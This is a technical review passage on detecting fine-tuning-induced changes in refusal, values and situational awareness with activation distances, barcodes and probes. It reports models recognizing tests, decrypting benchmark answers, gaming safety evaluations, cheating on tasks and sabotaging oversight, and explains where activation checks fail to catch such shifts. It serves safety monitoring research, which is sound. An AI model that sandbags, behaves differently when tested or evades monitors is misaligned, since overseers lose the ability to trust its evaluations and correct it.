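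*Geometric Realizations of Capability Spaces of Large Models and Zigzag Persistent Homology* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical framework for using zigzag persistence across checkpoints. Its spaces represent the capabilities a model shows on tests, not its activations. A model can gain some capabilities and lose others, so one checkpoint's space may not contain the previous one, and ordinary persistence does not suffice. The framework connects neighboring checkpoints through either the union or the intersection of their spaces, and some topological features depend on this choice.

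Liu and colleagues illustrate the framework with a small calculation covering four stages. They treat a topological change as only a possible sign of a new capability until robustness tests, comparisons with null models and separate behavioral tests support it. The same standard would be sensible for goal-relevant changes.

### Topology during grokking

The clearest link between loops and behavior comes from small models that learn arithmetic. In grokking, a model memorizes its training examples and then, much later, suddenly becomes accurate on new ones. Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues studied this in models that add two numbers modulo a prime (*Topological Signatures of Grokking*, 2026). These sums wrap around like the hours on a clock, so a circle is a natural way to represent the numbers.

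One study trained a two-layer transformer on 20% to 30% of all possible sums and computed barcodes from the vectors that represent the numbers. With 197 numbers, the longest loop had a length of about 0.08 while the model was memorizing. This length rose sharply when accuracy on new sums improved, then settled at 0.20 to 0.25. Models trained on more of the sums improved on new sums earlier, and their loops also grew earlier. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) found the same kind of jump in a separate experiment.

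Tang and colleagues also included runs in which the model kept training but never learned the rule, a control that the fine-tuning experiments lack. They shuffled some of the training answers, which makes the rule harder to learn. When they shuffled up to 10%, the transformer still learned the rule, and its accuracy on new sums was strongly correlated with the length of the longest loop. At 20% or more, the model memorized its examples but did not learn the rule within 60,000 steps, and the correlation largely disappeared. The loop's growth was therefore not a side effect of long training. A comparable test for refusal would include fine-tuning runs that change activations substantially but leave refusals unchanged.

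The order of events differed from the one Malhotra and colleagues found. In the transformer, accuracy changed about 1,000 steps before topology did. In a simpler network without attention, the two changed at about the same time. These experiments differ from fine-tuning in many ways, but they give little reason to expect that topology generally changes before behavior.

The loop was also easy to interpret because the task has a known circular structure. When Tang and colleagues repeated the analysis on networks that recognize handwritten digits, the longest loop grew slowly and no single loop stood out. Refusal and values have no known circular structure either, so a longer loop in a fine-tuned model would be much harder to interpret.

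## Could a distance reveal a change in refusal?

A distance between activations can reveal some changes in refusal but not others. A model may refuse less because its activations separate harmful from harmless prompts less clearly, or because its later layers respond differently to the same activations. Most studies of refusal measure particular directions in activation space, so we largely have to infer what CKA, Procrustes distance, RSA and barcodes would show.

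### From one direction to a cone

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that one direction largely controls whether a chat model refuses. The usual estimate of this refusal direction comes from averages at one layer and token position:

*r* = average activation on harmful prompts − average activation on harmless prompts

Researchers then scale *r* to length 1. Changing an activation's component along *r* can make a model refuse harmless requests or answer harmful ones, so the direction has a causal effect on refusal.

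Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for such directions by optimization instead of averaging. In Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found several directions that control refusal, as well as cones of such directions. A cone contains every weighted sum of a few perpendicular directions, with weights of zero or more. They also found that a change along one direction can affect a perpendicular direction in later layers, so perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent.

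The standard refusal direction, which is the average difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts, also contains more than refusal. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed it from Gemma 2 2B's activations, the model's TruthfulQA score fell from 55.8 to 47.8. Removing their optimized direction lowered the score only to 51.4. A change along the standard direction may therefore partly reflect something other than refusal.

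### Recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguish a model's recognition of harm from its refusal. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which includes markers that the chat format adds. The most informative prompts were harmful ones that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. Activations for these prompts clustered by harmfulness at the end of the instruction, but by refusal at the end of the whole prompt. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of only about 0.1.

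To test the distinction, Zhao and colleagues added a question about whether the request could cause harm. Pushing a harmless request's activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing them along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Since "No" can also be a word of refusal, the refusal direction may promote such words rather than represent a decision to decline. Zhao and colleagues also raise this possibility.

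Other models show a similar separation. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the change in activations accompanying refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer. The size of that change grew from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18.

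The choice of token and layer therefore affects what a distance can detect. When Zhao and colleagues trained models to accept harmful requests, the models' internal signal of harmfulness remained largely unchanged. A distance computed at the end of the instruction could be small even though the model had stopped refusing such requests.

### Refusal directions during fine-tuning

Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, tracked the refusal direction during ordinary fine-tuning. They used LoRA to train three chat models for ten epochs on 6,659 reasoning examples and 10,000 general dialogues. At each checkpoint, they re-estimated the direction and computed its cosine with the original. The direction turned most sharply during the first epoch. In the two Llama models, it turned more in deeper layers. In Qwen2, it turned most in the middle layers, but also considerably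 in the deeper ones.

They also trained versions with a penalty for changing the activations' components along the original refusal direction. The penalty was strongest at the start. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that did not produce a recognizable refusal.

| Model | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 6.1 | 61.2 | 20.5 |
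| LLaMA3-8B | 5.7 | 71.3 | 37.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.9 | 69.1 | 33.5 |

The penalty reduced both the rotation and the loss of refusals without lowering accuracy on the reasoning task. This is better evidence than a correlation over time, but the penalty may also have limited other changes. Penalizing movement along an unrelated direction would be a useful control. Comparison with unrelated directions matters for the cosines too, because Tsatsos found that control directions turned about as much as a safety direction.

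Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, measured a refusal cone with four basis directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct during harmful fine-tuning. Projected magnitude is the length of a harmful prompt's activation after projection into the space spanned by the original cone, relative to its value in the original model. Alignment is the cosine between the whole activation and that projection. Cone drift compares the original space with one re-estimated at each checkpoint, and is 0 if they are identical.

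| Training step | Projected magnitude | Alignment | Cone drift | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.00 | 7% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 11% |
| 200 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 17% |
| 400 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 23% |
| 700 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 31% |
| 1,000 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.31 | 41% |

Dividing projected magnitude by alignment gives a rough estimate of the activations' total length. This estimate fell only from 1.10 at the start to 1.08 at the end, so measuring overall length would have shown little change even though the refusal component shrank by a third.

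Checking only one direction in the cone could also have been misleading. The original activations were spread almost evenly over the four directions, but the first direction's share rose from 26% to 46%. Together with the projected magnitudes, these shares imply that the component along the first direction grew slightly, from about 0.52 to 0.56, while the other three shrank.

All the quantities in the table change steadily with training, so they would correlate even if they were unrelated. Comparing separate runs is more informative. Asif and Amiri trained models with different penalties for movement within the refusal space. With no penalty, the final magnitude was 0.68 and the model answered 41% of harmful requests, compared with 0.96 and 7% with the strongest penalty. Performance on other tasks fell only from 0.781 to 0.749. But the magnitudes come from harmful prompts alone, so they do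 not show whether the representations of harmful and harmless prompts moved closer together or shifted in the same direction.

*Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that the best layer and token position for estimating the refusal direction can change after fine-tuning. In a version of Llama-2-7b-chat trained on medical data, strengthening the base model's direction at the new layer reduced one automated attack's success from 31% to 4%. The old direction still worked, so someone comparing the two models at a fixed layer could have mistaken a change of location for a loss. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that a direction updated during training was very unstable, and uses one computed in advance instead.

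### Which distances respond to which changes?

The four-prompt example can represent four ways refusal might change. The harmful pair starts 4 units to the right of the harmless pair, so the refusal direction is horizontal. First, the gap between the pairs can narrow. Second, prompts can cross from one group to the other. Third, the refusal direction can rotate, which we can represent by adding a third coordinate and moving the harmful pair from (4, 0, 0) and (4, 1, 0) to (0, 0, 4) and (0, 1, 4). Fourth, the activations can stay the same while later layers stop using the gap.

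| Change | CKA | Plain Procrustes | RSA | H0 bottleneck | SRTD-lite | Gap along the original direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Gap halved | 0.98 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Prompts B and C swapped | 0.12 | 4.24 | 0.50 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Refusal direction rotated by 90° | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Later layers stop using the gap | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

These values follow from the definitions, not from experiments on refusal. Malhotra and colleagues ran the closest direct test of barcodes. Refusal rates stayed at 2–3% in the base models and rose to 8–40% in Phi-3, but they did not measure a refusal direction, so their results do not show which kind of change occurred.

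**The gap narrows.** Procrustes distance, barcode distances and the RTD family should all change if the gap is large compared with other differences between prompts. CKA may barely change if refusal accounts for little of the variance, and RSA may not change at all. In high-dimensional point clouds, the effect on distances can be tiny. The barcode moved by only 0.14 in the earlier stability example.

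**Some prompts cross over.** Paired measures are the better choice here. Suppose 38 of 375 harmful prompts join the harmless group. The two groups remain just as far apart, so the longest H0 bar need not change. CKA would fall to 0.82 if the gap accounted for all the variance, but it could stay much closer to 1 with other variation in the cloud. Zhao and colleagues' clusters suggest that prompts a model stops refusing would cross over in the representations at the end of the prompt, but this is an inference from prompts within one model, not a comparison of two checkpoints.

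**The direction rotates.** None of the distances in the table changes under this rotation, and neither would RTD or NTS. In practice, the refusal direction may instead turn toward directions that other features already use, which would change some distances.

Whether a rotation affects refusal depends on the later layers. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) found that a single rotation maps a transformer's refusal representation onto that of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a model without attention, and that the rotated representation still controls refusal there. A rotated representation can therefore work as before if the later layers match it. If a fine-tuned model's later layers still rely on the old direction, the same rotation could prevent refusals.

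The cosine between the old and new refusal directions can be low even if the representation has not rotated. In the four-prompt example, swapping B and C changes which prompts enter each average, and this turns the estimated direction by 90°, from horizontal to vertical. Du and colleagues' cosines could therefore reflect prompts crossing over, rotation, or both.

### Projection onto the original direction

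The simplest alternative to these distances is to project each activation onto the base model's refusal direction, *r*, by taking their inner product. The gap is the difference between the average projections for harmful and harmless prompts. This method takes one inner product per prompt and tests directly for the property of interest.

Measuring along the correct direction helps most when refusal is a small part of a high-dimensional cloud. In the earlier example with 4,096 coordinates of random variation and a gap of 4 units, halving the gap changes the typical distance between a harmful prompt and a harmless one only from 90.60 to 90.53. Along the correct direction, the gap falls from 4 to 2, and its standard error is only about 0.07 with 375 prompts of each kind.

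In practice, the refusal direction must be estimated from data, and the estimate can be poor. With 375 prompts of each kind in this example, the estimated direction would have a cosine of about 0.65 with the true one. The gap along the estimated direction would appear to be about 6.2 on the prompts used to estimate it, but would be 2.6 on new prompts. Halving the true gap would still halve the gap on new prompts, to 1.3, so the test would work on them. Even with no change in the model, directions estimated from two separate sets of prompts would have a cosine of only about 0.42, so comparisons of refusal directions should use the same prompts for both checkpoints. Real activations usually vary in fewer directions than in this example, which makes these errors smaller.

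The projections of individual prompts contain more information than their average. The average gap falls by about 10% if 10% of harmful prompts join the harmless group, or if every harmful prompt moves a tenth of the way toward it. The two changes could affect refusals very differently, and a histogram of the projections would distinguish them.

Projection can also detect a shift that all prompts share. In the four-prompt example, suppose the model refuses any prompt with a horizontal coordinate above 2. Moving all four prompts 2 units left would stop every refusal but leave the gap at 4 and every distance in the table unchanged. The average projections of the two groups would show the shift, so a check should record them as well as the gap. The upward trend along a compliance direction in *DataShield* suggests that such shifts may occur in practice.

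Projection's main weakness is that it depends on the model's coordinates. If the refusal direction rotated by 30° to 35°, as the safety direction did in Tsatsos's distilled models, the gap along the original direction would fall to 82–87% of its former size, even if later layers had adjusted to the rotation. A single direction can also miss changes elsewhere in a refusal cone, and it isn't a general test for changes in other goals.

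*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (2025) looks for changes without choosing a direction first. It fits a linear map from the activations before safety fine-tuning to those after it, then extracts the main directions in which the map changes them. But with only 750 prompts for 4,096 coordinates, many different maps would fit the data equally well.

### When later layers stop using the representation

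If fine-tuning changes only the layers after the one being measured, the activations at that layer are identical before and after. Every distance between the two clouds is zero, and the projections are unchanged. More prompts or a more sensitive measure would not reveal the change. It can appear only in later activations, in the weights or in the model's output.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence that something close to this happens in *When Safety Routing Breaks*. They took a version of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that refused every harmful request in their test and fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless examples. Afterward, it answered 59.6% of the harmful requests. When they used LoRA instead, it answered 11.0%.

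They then applied the model's final output step to the activations at each layer, to see which next words those activations made likely. After fine-tuning, the score for refusal words still rose through the middle and later layers, but the score for compliance words rose earlier and ended higher. The refusal signal was therefore still present, but it did not determine the answer.

To locate the cause, they replaced the fine-tuned model's activation at the start of its reply with the original model's activation, one layer at a time. At the final layer, this restored 96.9% of the original preference for refusal, which is nearly guaranteed because only the output step follows that layer. The effect was smaller at earlier layers, which suggests that later layers no longer turned the original activations into a refusal. However, later layers also use information from other token positions, where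 the test did not replace activations.

Ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of harmful answers back to 0%. Starting each reply with a refusal phrase reduced it to 2.1% without changing the weights. Both results suggest that much of the model's representation of harmful requests remained intact.

The compliance signal had already grown before the final layer, so the activations did change to some extent. Some distances might have detected that growth, but Guo and colleagues did not compute them. A distance at the final layer could also have been large for other reasons, because the same fine-tuning reduced the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 63.1% to 47.2%.

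*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) proposes a more specific measurement. It compares the evidence for refusal just before and just after each component of a layer adds its output, separately for harmful and harmless prompts. Applying this to both checkpoints could show where the fine-tuned model stops turning recognition of harm into refusal.

Another option is to measure the weights. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) estimates how sensitive a model's probabilities for safe answers are to changes in each part of the weights. Its overlap score is high when fine-tuning moves the weights in directions to which those probabilities are sensitive. Because the score also covers the later layers, it could detect a change that leaves earlier activations untouched.

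They tested the score on Qwen3-1.7B and LLaMA-3.2-3B with seven training datasets. With full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for the datasets that made the models more harmful. The exception was a set of 100 instruction examples chosen because their gradients were similar to those of harmful data. With LoRA, the score had no clear relationship to harmfulness, possibly because LoRA introduces intruder dimensions.

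Springer and colleagues also explain why an early check might find little. Under their assumptions, training first moves the weights almost perpendicular to the sensitive directions, but the curvature of the training objective gradually bends the path toward them. Movement along the sensitive directions then grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power, so doubling a short training run would multiply the minimum loss of safety by 16. The result applies only near the start of training, and it describes movement in the weights, so it cannot be used to predict how large a distance between activations would be.

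## Could a distance reveal a change in values or situational awareness?

A distance could reveal some of these changes, but the clearest evidence so far comes from averages and probes. Fine-tuning can move many prompts' activations in the same direction, but CKA and Procrustes distance discard the part of the movement that all prompts share. RSA and barcodes also discard it when they are based on Euclidean distances. Values and situational awareness are also harder to check against behavior than refusal, because they have no simple measure like the share of harmful requests a model declines.

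### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the best-studied case of fine-tuning that changes something like a model's values. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, notes that the rate of these answers was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on a set of 48. Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same code, presented as material for a security course, and the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the implied intent mattered more than the code itself.

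Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. Models they trained on correct advice about the same subjects stayed aligned. Most experiments on distances lack this kind of comparison with harmless fine-tunes on matching topics.

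Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to find out what had changed inside GPT-4o. They ran 44 prompts through the model before and after fine-tuning and ranked the features by how much their average activation rose. For each of the top 1,000, they added the feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether the model's answers became misaligned. This left ten features that could cause misalignment in the original model and reduce it in the fine-tuned ones. The strongest activates on quotations from morally questionable characters, so they call it the "toxic persona" feature. The rise in this one feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. Similar features could separate them even from a single prompt.

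With so many features to choose from, some could separate the models perfectly by chance. For nine misaligned and nine aligned models, an unrelated feature has about a 1 in 49,000 chance of doing this. Among 2.1 million such features, about 43 would. The steering results are stronger evidence than perfect separation because they show that the feature affects behavior.

The feature may also give an early warning. Wang and colleagues trained models on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. At 5% incorrect data, the feature's activation had already risen substantially, although the models still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misaligned answers appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the same test but showed more deception and sabotage of oversight in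 other tests. The rise at 5% may therefore not have been a false alarm, although nothing in those models' answers confirmed it.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was an easy case, because they already knew which misbehavior to look for and the fine-tuning was short and narrow. However, when they ranked the features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100.

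### A direction that misaligned models share

Separately trained misaligned models change in similar ways. Nadaf studied versions of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. Independently trained versions shared a direction in activation space, with a similarity of 0.90 compared with 0.11 expected by chance. A direction estimated from one known misaligned model could therefore help detect another, at least when both come from the same parent model.

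The original model already contained a related structure. Nadaf ran each of the model's responses through the model twice, describing the speaker as reckless the first time and as careful the second. The words were identical, so the difference in activations came from the description. Nadaf extracted four main directions of difference for each of four subjects, and the sets for different subjects overlapped about 650 times more than random sets would. About 82% of what they shared lay outside the corresponding directions for writing style.

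When Nadaf removed these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to 0%. Removing random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. But removing the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so the effect was not specific to broad misalignment.

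Ordinary drift can also move a model toward misaligned answers. Nadaf estimated how strongly the first training step on different data pushes the model toward such answers, and found a cosine of 0.023 for harmless chat and 0.019 for insecure code. Models trained on insecure code also did not give misaligned answers more often than models trained on the same code presented as educational material (1.8–5.2% versus 4.5–8.0%). A distance that ranked the insecure-code models as more misaligned would have matched the intent behind the training data but not the models' answers.

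### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a direction in activation space for a character trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency toward evil. Researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors in 2025 and found that the shift in a model's activations along a vector during fine-tuning correlated with how strongly the model later showed the trait. The shift is measured by projecting activations onto the vector, as with the original refusal direction.

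Persona vectors and misalignment directions overlap only partly. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.17 between persona vectors and the main misalignment feature in a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on risky financial advice. Two random directions in that model's 3,584 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.017, so the overlap is larger than chance, but the angle is still about 80°.

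The choice of prompts affects whether a change in personality is visible in a model's activations. *Personality Vector* (2025) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with versions fine-tuned to have particular personalities. On a personality questionnaire, the cosine similarity between the original model's activations and those of the fine-tuned versions declined steadily with depth. On mathematics problems, the activations did not differ significantly.

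A model's beliefs about facts may also stay stable while its character changes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a model to play each of 30 personas and trained a new probe on each version to distinguish true statements from false ones. The new probes' directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.97 with the original probe's direction.

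Other changes of character can move the trait prompts toward neutral ones or move both together. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) edited five traits out of a Llama model and compared 250 prompts about each trait with 250 matched neutral prompts. For impoliteness, apathy and evil, the trait prompts moved toward the neutral ones, which stayed roughly in place. For hallucination, both groups moved in the same direction. These results are only a rough guide because they come from a two-dimensional map that distorts distances. Some distances can detect the narrowing gap between groups in the first pattern, whereas the second pattern is largely a shared shift.

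### Personas that move together

A small study posted on a research forum in 2026 looked for such shifts across many personas. The researchers prompted models to play between 48 and 200 roles and averaged the activations for each role, producing a cloud of points with one point per persona. They then compared the clouds of several models with those of misaligned versions. A single vector accounted for most of the movement, and no persona moved in the opposite direction.

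The shift also appeared in a control model that had stayed aligned, so it seems to be a sign of narrow fine-tuning in general. Steering against it reduced misalignment in Qwen models but not in Llama. The paper calls its results preliminary because each model family had only three to five fine-tuned versions, and only the Qwen family had enough to test for statistical significance. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cautions that changes to a model's default Assistant persona can be more complex than a rigid shift.

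### Why shared shifts are invisible to these measures

Suppose fine-tuning adds the same vector *v* to every activation, so that *y*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ + *v*. The average activation also moves by *v*, which gives two equations:

*y*ᵢ − mean of *y* = *x*ᵢ − mean of *x*

*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ = *x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ

The first equation means that the centered clouds are identical, so CKA and Procrustes distance do not change. The second means that every pairwise Euclidean distance is the same, so RSA, barcodes, RTD and NTS do not change when they use Euclidean distances. Both results hold for any length of *v*. Cosine dissimilarity and correlation distance, which are also common choices, generally do change because they depend on where the origin is.

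Analysts often remove the shift on purpose. *SliceFine* (2025) removes it when using CKA to compare a model with its fine-tuned version, and *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) uses Procrustes alignment to discard translation, rotation and scale. This makes sense for comparing shapes, but it can remove the main effect of fine-tuning.

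Real fine-tuning also moves prompts individually. Each movement is the sum of the average movement *m* and a remainder *r*ᵢ, and the remainders add up to zero. For *N* prompts, the total squared movement then splits into two parts:

sum of ‖*y*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ‖² = *N*‖*m*‖² + sum of ‖*r*ᵢ‖²

The vector *m* is the mean difference between the two checkpoints, which takes one subtraction per prompt to compute. Only what remains of each prompt's shift after subtracting *m* can affect the shape of the cloud.

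For example, suppose each of 750 activations moves 1 unit in a shared direction and 1 unit in a random direction of its own. The random movements nearly cancel in the average, leaving a vector about 0.04 units long, so the mean difference recovers the shared shift almost perfectly. The Procrustes distance is at most about 27 and would be the same without the shared shift.

The four-prompt example shows that neither kind of measure can replace the other:

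| Change | Length of mean difference | CKA | Plain Procrustes | H0 bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts move 2 units left | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gap closed | 1.5 | 0.75 | 3 | 2 |
| Prompts B and C swapped | 0 | 0.12 | 4.24 | 0 |

When B and C swap places, their movements are equal and opposite, so the mean difference is zero. The mean difference also requires shared coordinates. Its direction is more informative than its length because harmless fine-tuning shifts activations too. Wang and colleagues' feature ranking similarly compares average activations before and after fine-tuning. It can use a single prompt, whereas a measure of shape needs at least two and usually hundreds.

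### When one persona moves more than the others

The forum study also found a change that affects shape. Within each model family, the misalignment rate was higher when the assistant persona had moved farther from its original position than the typical persona had. Subtracting the typical movement removes the shared shift and leaves a change in the distances between personas.

Some distances could detect a change in values or situational awareness, but only weakly. Suppose 200 personas, including the assistant, are at a distance *R* from the center in perpendicular directions, and the assistant then moves by *R* in a new direction. CKA falls only to 0.998, because the other 199 points have not moved. The H0 bottleneck distance is 0.32*R*, but it would be the same if the pirate or poet persona had moved instead. Measuring the assistant's movement directly avoids this ambiguity.

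*Persona-Model Collapse* summarizes shape differently, using the participation ratio, which is a cloud's effective number of dimensions. It compares persona clouds in the original Qwen3, a version trained on secure code and a version trained on insecure code. Each trained version comes from a single run, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the data from that of the random seed.

Like barcodes, the participation ratio does not depend on which point represents which persona. In the four-prompt example, it is 1.12 before fine-tuning, 2 after the gap closes and 1.12 again after the swap. In the forum study, the ratio rose in every fine-tuned model, including the controls, so a rise is not specific to misalignment.

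### Recognizing a test

Researchers have mostly measured one part of situational awareness, evaluation awareness, which is a model's ability to recognize when it is being tested. O'Brien writes in *Evaluation Awareness* that a model could exploit this ability by deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous capabilities or by appearing safer and more cooperative than it is.

Companies and journalists have reported many examples during 2026:

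- Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers.
- Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of US models within a few months.
- AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), a news summary from December, reports that OpenAI's newer models can often tell when they are in a test.

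Training seems to contribute to situational awareness. OpenAI found that o3 and newer models reasoned more about their situation as reinforcement learning progressed, even though the training was meant to improve capabilities.

Recognizing a test does not always change behavior. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' safety decisions in tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved more safely when they recognized a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured improved its performance when the description was correct and worsened it when the description was wrong.

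In a later experiment, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. This result is compatible with Hsu and Arnesen's, despite the apparent conflict, because the line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. It is tentative, since it comes from a few days' work on one environment.

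Evaluation awareness could also affect a check based on activations, because the prompts in the check are a kind of test. If fine-tuning made a model treat every prompt as a test, all the activations might shift in roughly the same direction, and the distances would barely change. The model might still have started to behave differently in tests and in real use. This is an inference from the translation argument, since none of these reports measured activations this way.

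### Probes for evaluation awareness

Most probes for evaluation awareness are differences between mean activations. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) subtracted the average activation in deployment contexts, which imitate real use, from the average in testing contexts. It did this for six datasets at each of 80 layers, then chose the best of the 480 probes using a separate benchmark. Its controls were random directions and simple classifiers based on prompt length or special tokens. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to open models of different sizes and found that the signal grew with model size.

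Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tracked the signal through training. They built each probe from 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested whether it could separate real conversations from questions in MASK, an honesty benchmark. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the probe correctly ranks a random pair of prompts, one from each group, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe at the best layer scored above 0.7 in all six models.

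The 7- and 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models have checkpoints from four stages: the base model, supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reasoning training. The base models already separated the two kinds of prompt, and supervised fine-tuning made the separation clearer. It also turned the probe direction by about 44° in the smaller model and 34° in the larger one (cosines of 0.72 and 0.83 with the base model's direction). Between any two of the three later stages, the cosine was at least 0.998.

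The large early turn may not be specific to evaluation awareness. Unrelated directions may have turned as much, as they did in Tsatsos's distilled models, and Heidari and colleagues report no control for this.

The probe direction was stable in the later stages, but the models still changed in ways that a comparison of probe directions alone would have missed. Steering along the direction had a stronger effect on the models' statements about being in a test after each stage. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of answers with at least a possible sign of evaluation awareness was 0.9% in the base model, 3.4% after supervised fine-tuning and 6.1% after reasoning training. The later layers may have learned to use the direction differently, as can happen with refusal.

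The probes also don't predict what a model writes about a particular prompt. The rank correlation between probe scores and statements of awareness never exceeded 0.19 in absolute value, close to the result for random directions. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tested how well ten probes could predict when a model would emit a special marker. The best had a median score of 0.661 across four benchmarks. Four directions built from contrasting prompts had medians of 0.45 to 0.56, although one reached 0.931 on a single benchmark.

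A signal this weak would be almost impossible to find in the distances between prompts. If the scores in each group are normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.7 means the groups' averages differ by about 0.74 standard deviations along the probe direction. In the earlier noise example with 4,096 coordinates, the typical distance between a test prompt and a deployment prompt would be 90.51. If the model became much better at recognizing tests and the AUROC rose to 0.95, that distance would increase only to 90.54.

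### Prompts that look like tests

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions and formal wording, while users tend to write casually. A probe meant to detect whether the model treats a prompt as a test may therefore detect the prompt's format instead.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) rewrote deployment prompts in the format of a benchmark, and an ordinary probe classified 94.5% of them as tests. A second probe, trained on examples in which format and purpose varied independently, misclassified 7.2% of the same prompts and recognized all the tests written in a casual style. This is evidence that the model represents purpose separately from format, although the ordinary probe mostly measured format. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also controls for such superficial cues.

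Heidari and colleagues avoided much of this problem when building their probes by using pairs of almost identical prompts. But they tested the probes on benchmark questions and real conversations, which differ in style, so part of the score above 0.7 could come from style.

The rectangle from the four-prompt example can illustrate the confound. Let the horizontal coordinate represent format and the vertical one purpose:

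| Prompt | Format | Purpose | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | chat | real use | (0, 0) |
| B | chat | test | (0, 1) |
| C | benchmark | real use | (4, 0) |
| D | benchmark | test | (4, 1) |

A researcher who compares only ordinary conversations with ordinary benchmarks has prompts A and D, which differ by (4, 1). That difference is 76° away from the direction for purpose, (0, 1). Comparing B with A and D with C keeps the format fixed and gives the correct direction.

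With all four prompts, two different changes can still give nearly the same scores. In the first, the model gets better at recognizing tests, and the gap between test and deployment prompts widens from 1 to 2. In the second, the model becomes less sensitive to format, and the gap between formats narrows from 4 to 3.

| Change | CKA | Plain Procrustes | RSA | H0 bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose gap widens | 0.983 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
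| Format gap narrows | 0.999 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Procrustes distance and the bottleneck distance cannot distinguish the two changes, and RSA detects neither. CKA responds more to the first change, but a single CKA score is not enough to identify the cause. Measuring the gap for purpose separately within each format would distinguish the two changes.

### Which distances have researchers tried?

| Target | Measures tried across checkpoints | Models | Topological distance |
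|---|---|---|---|
| Emergent misalignment | Average change in sparse autoencoder features; similarity of misalignment directions | GPT-4o, Qwen2.5-14B | None found |
| Character and personas | Movement along persona vectors, average shift, cosine similarity, participation ratio | Mainly Qwen and Llama models | None found |
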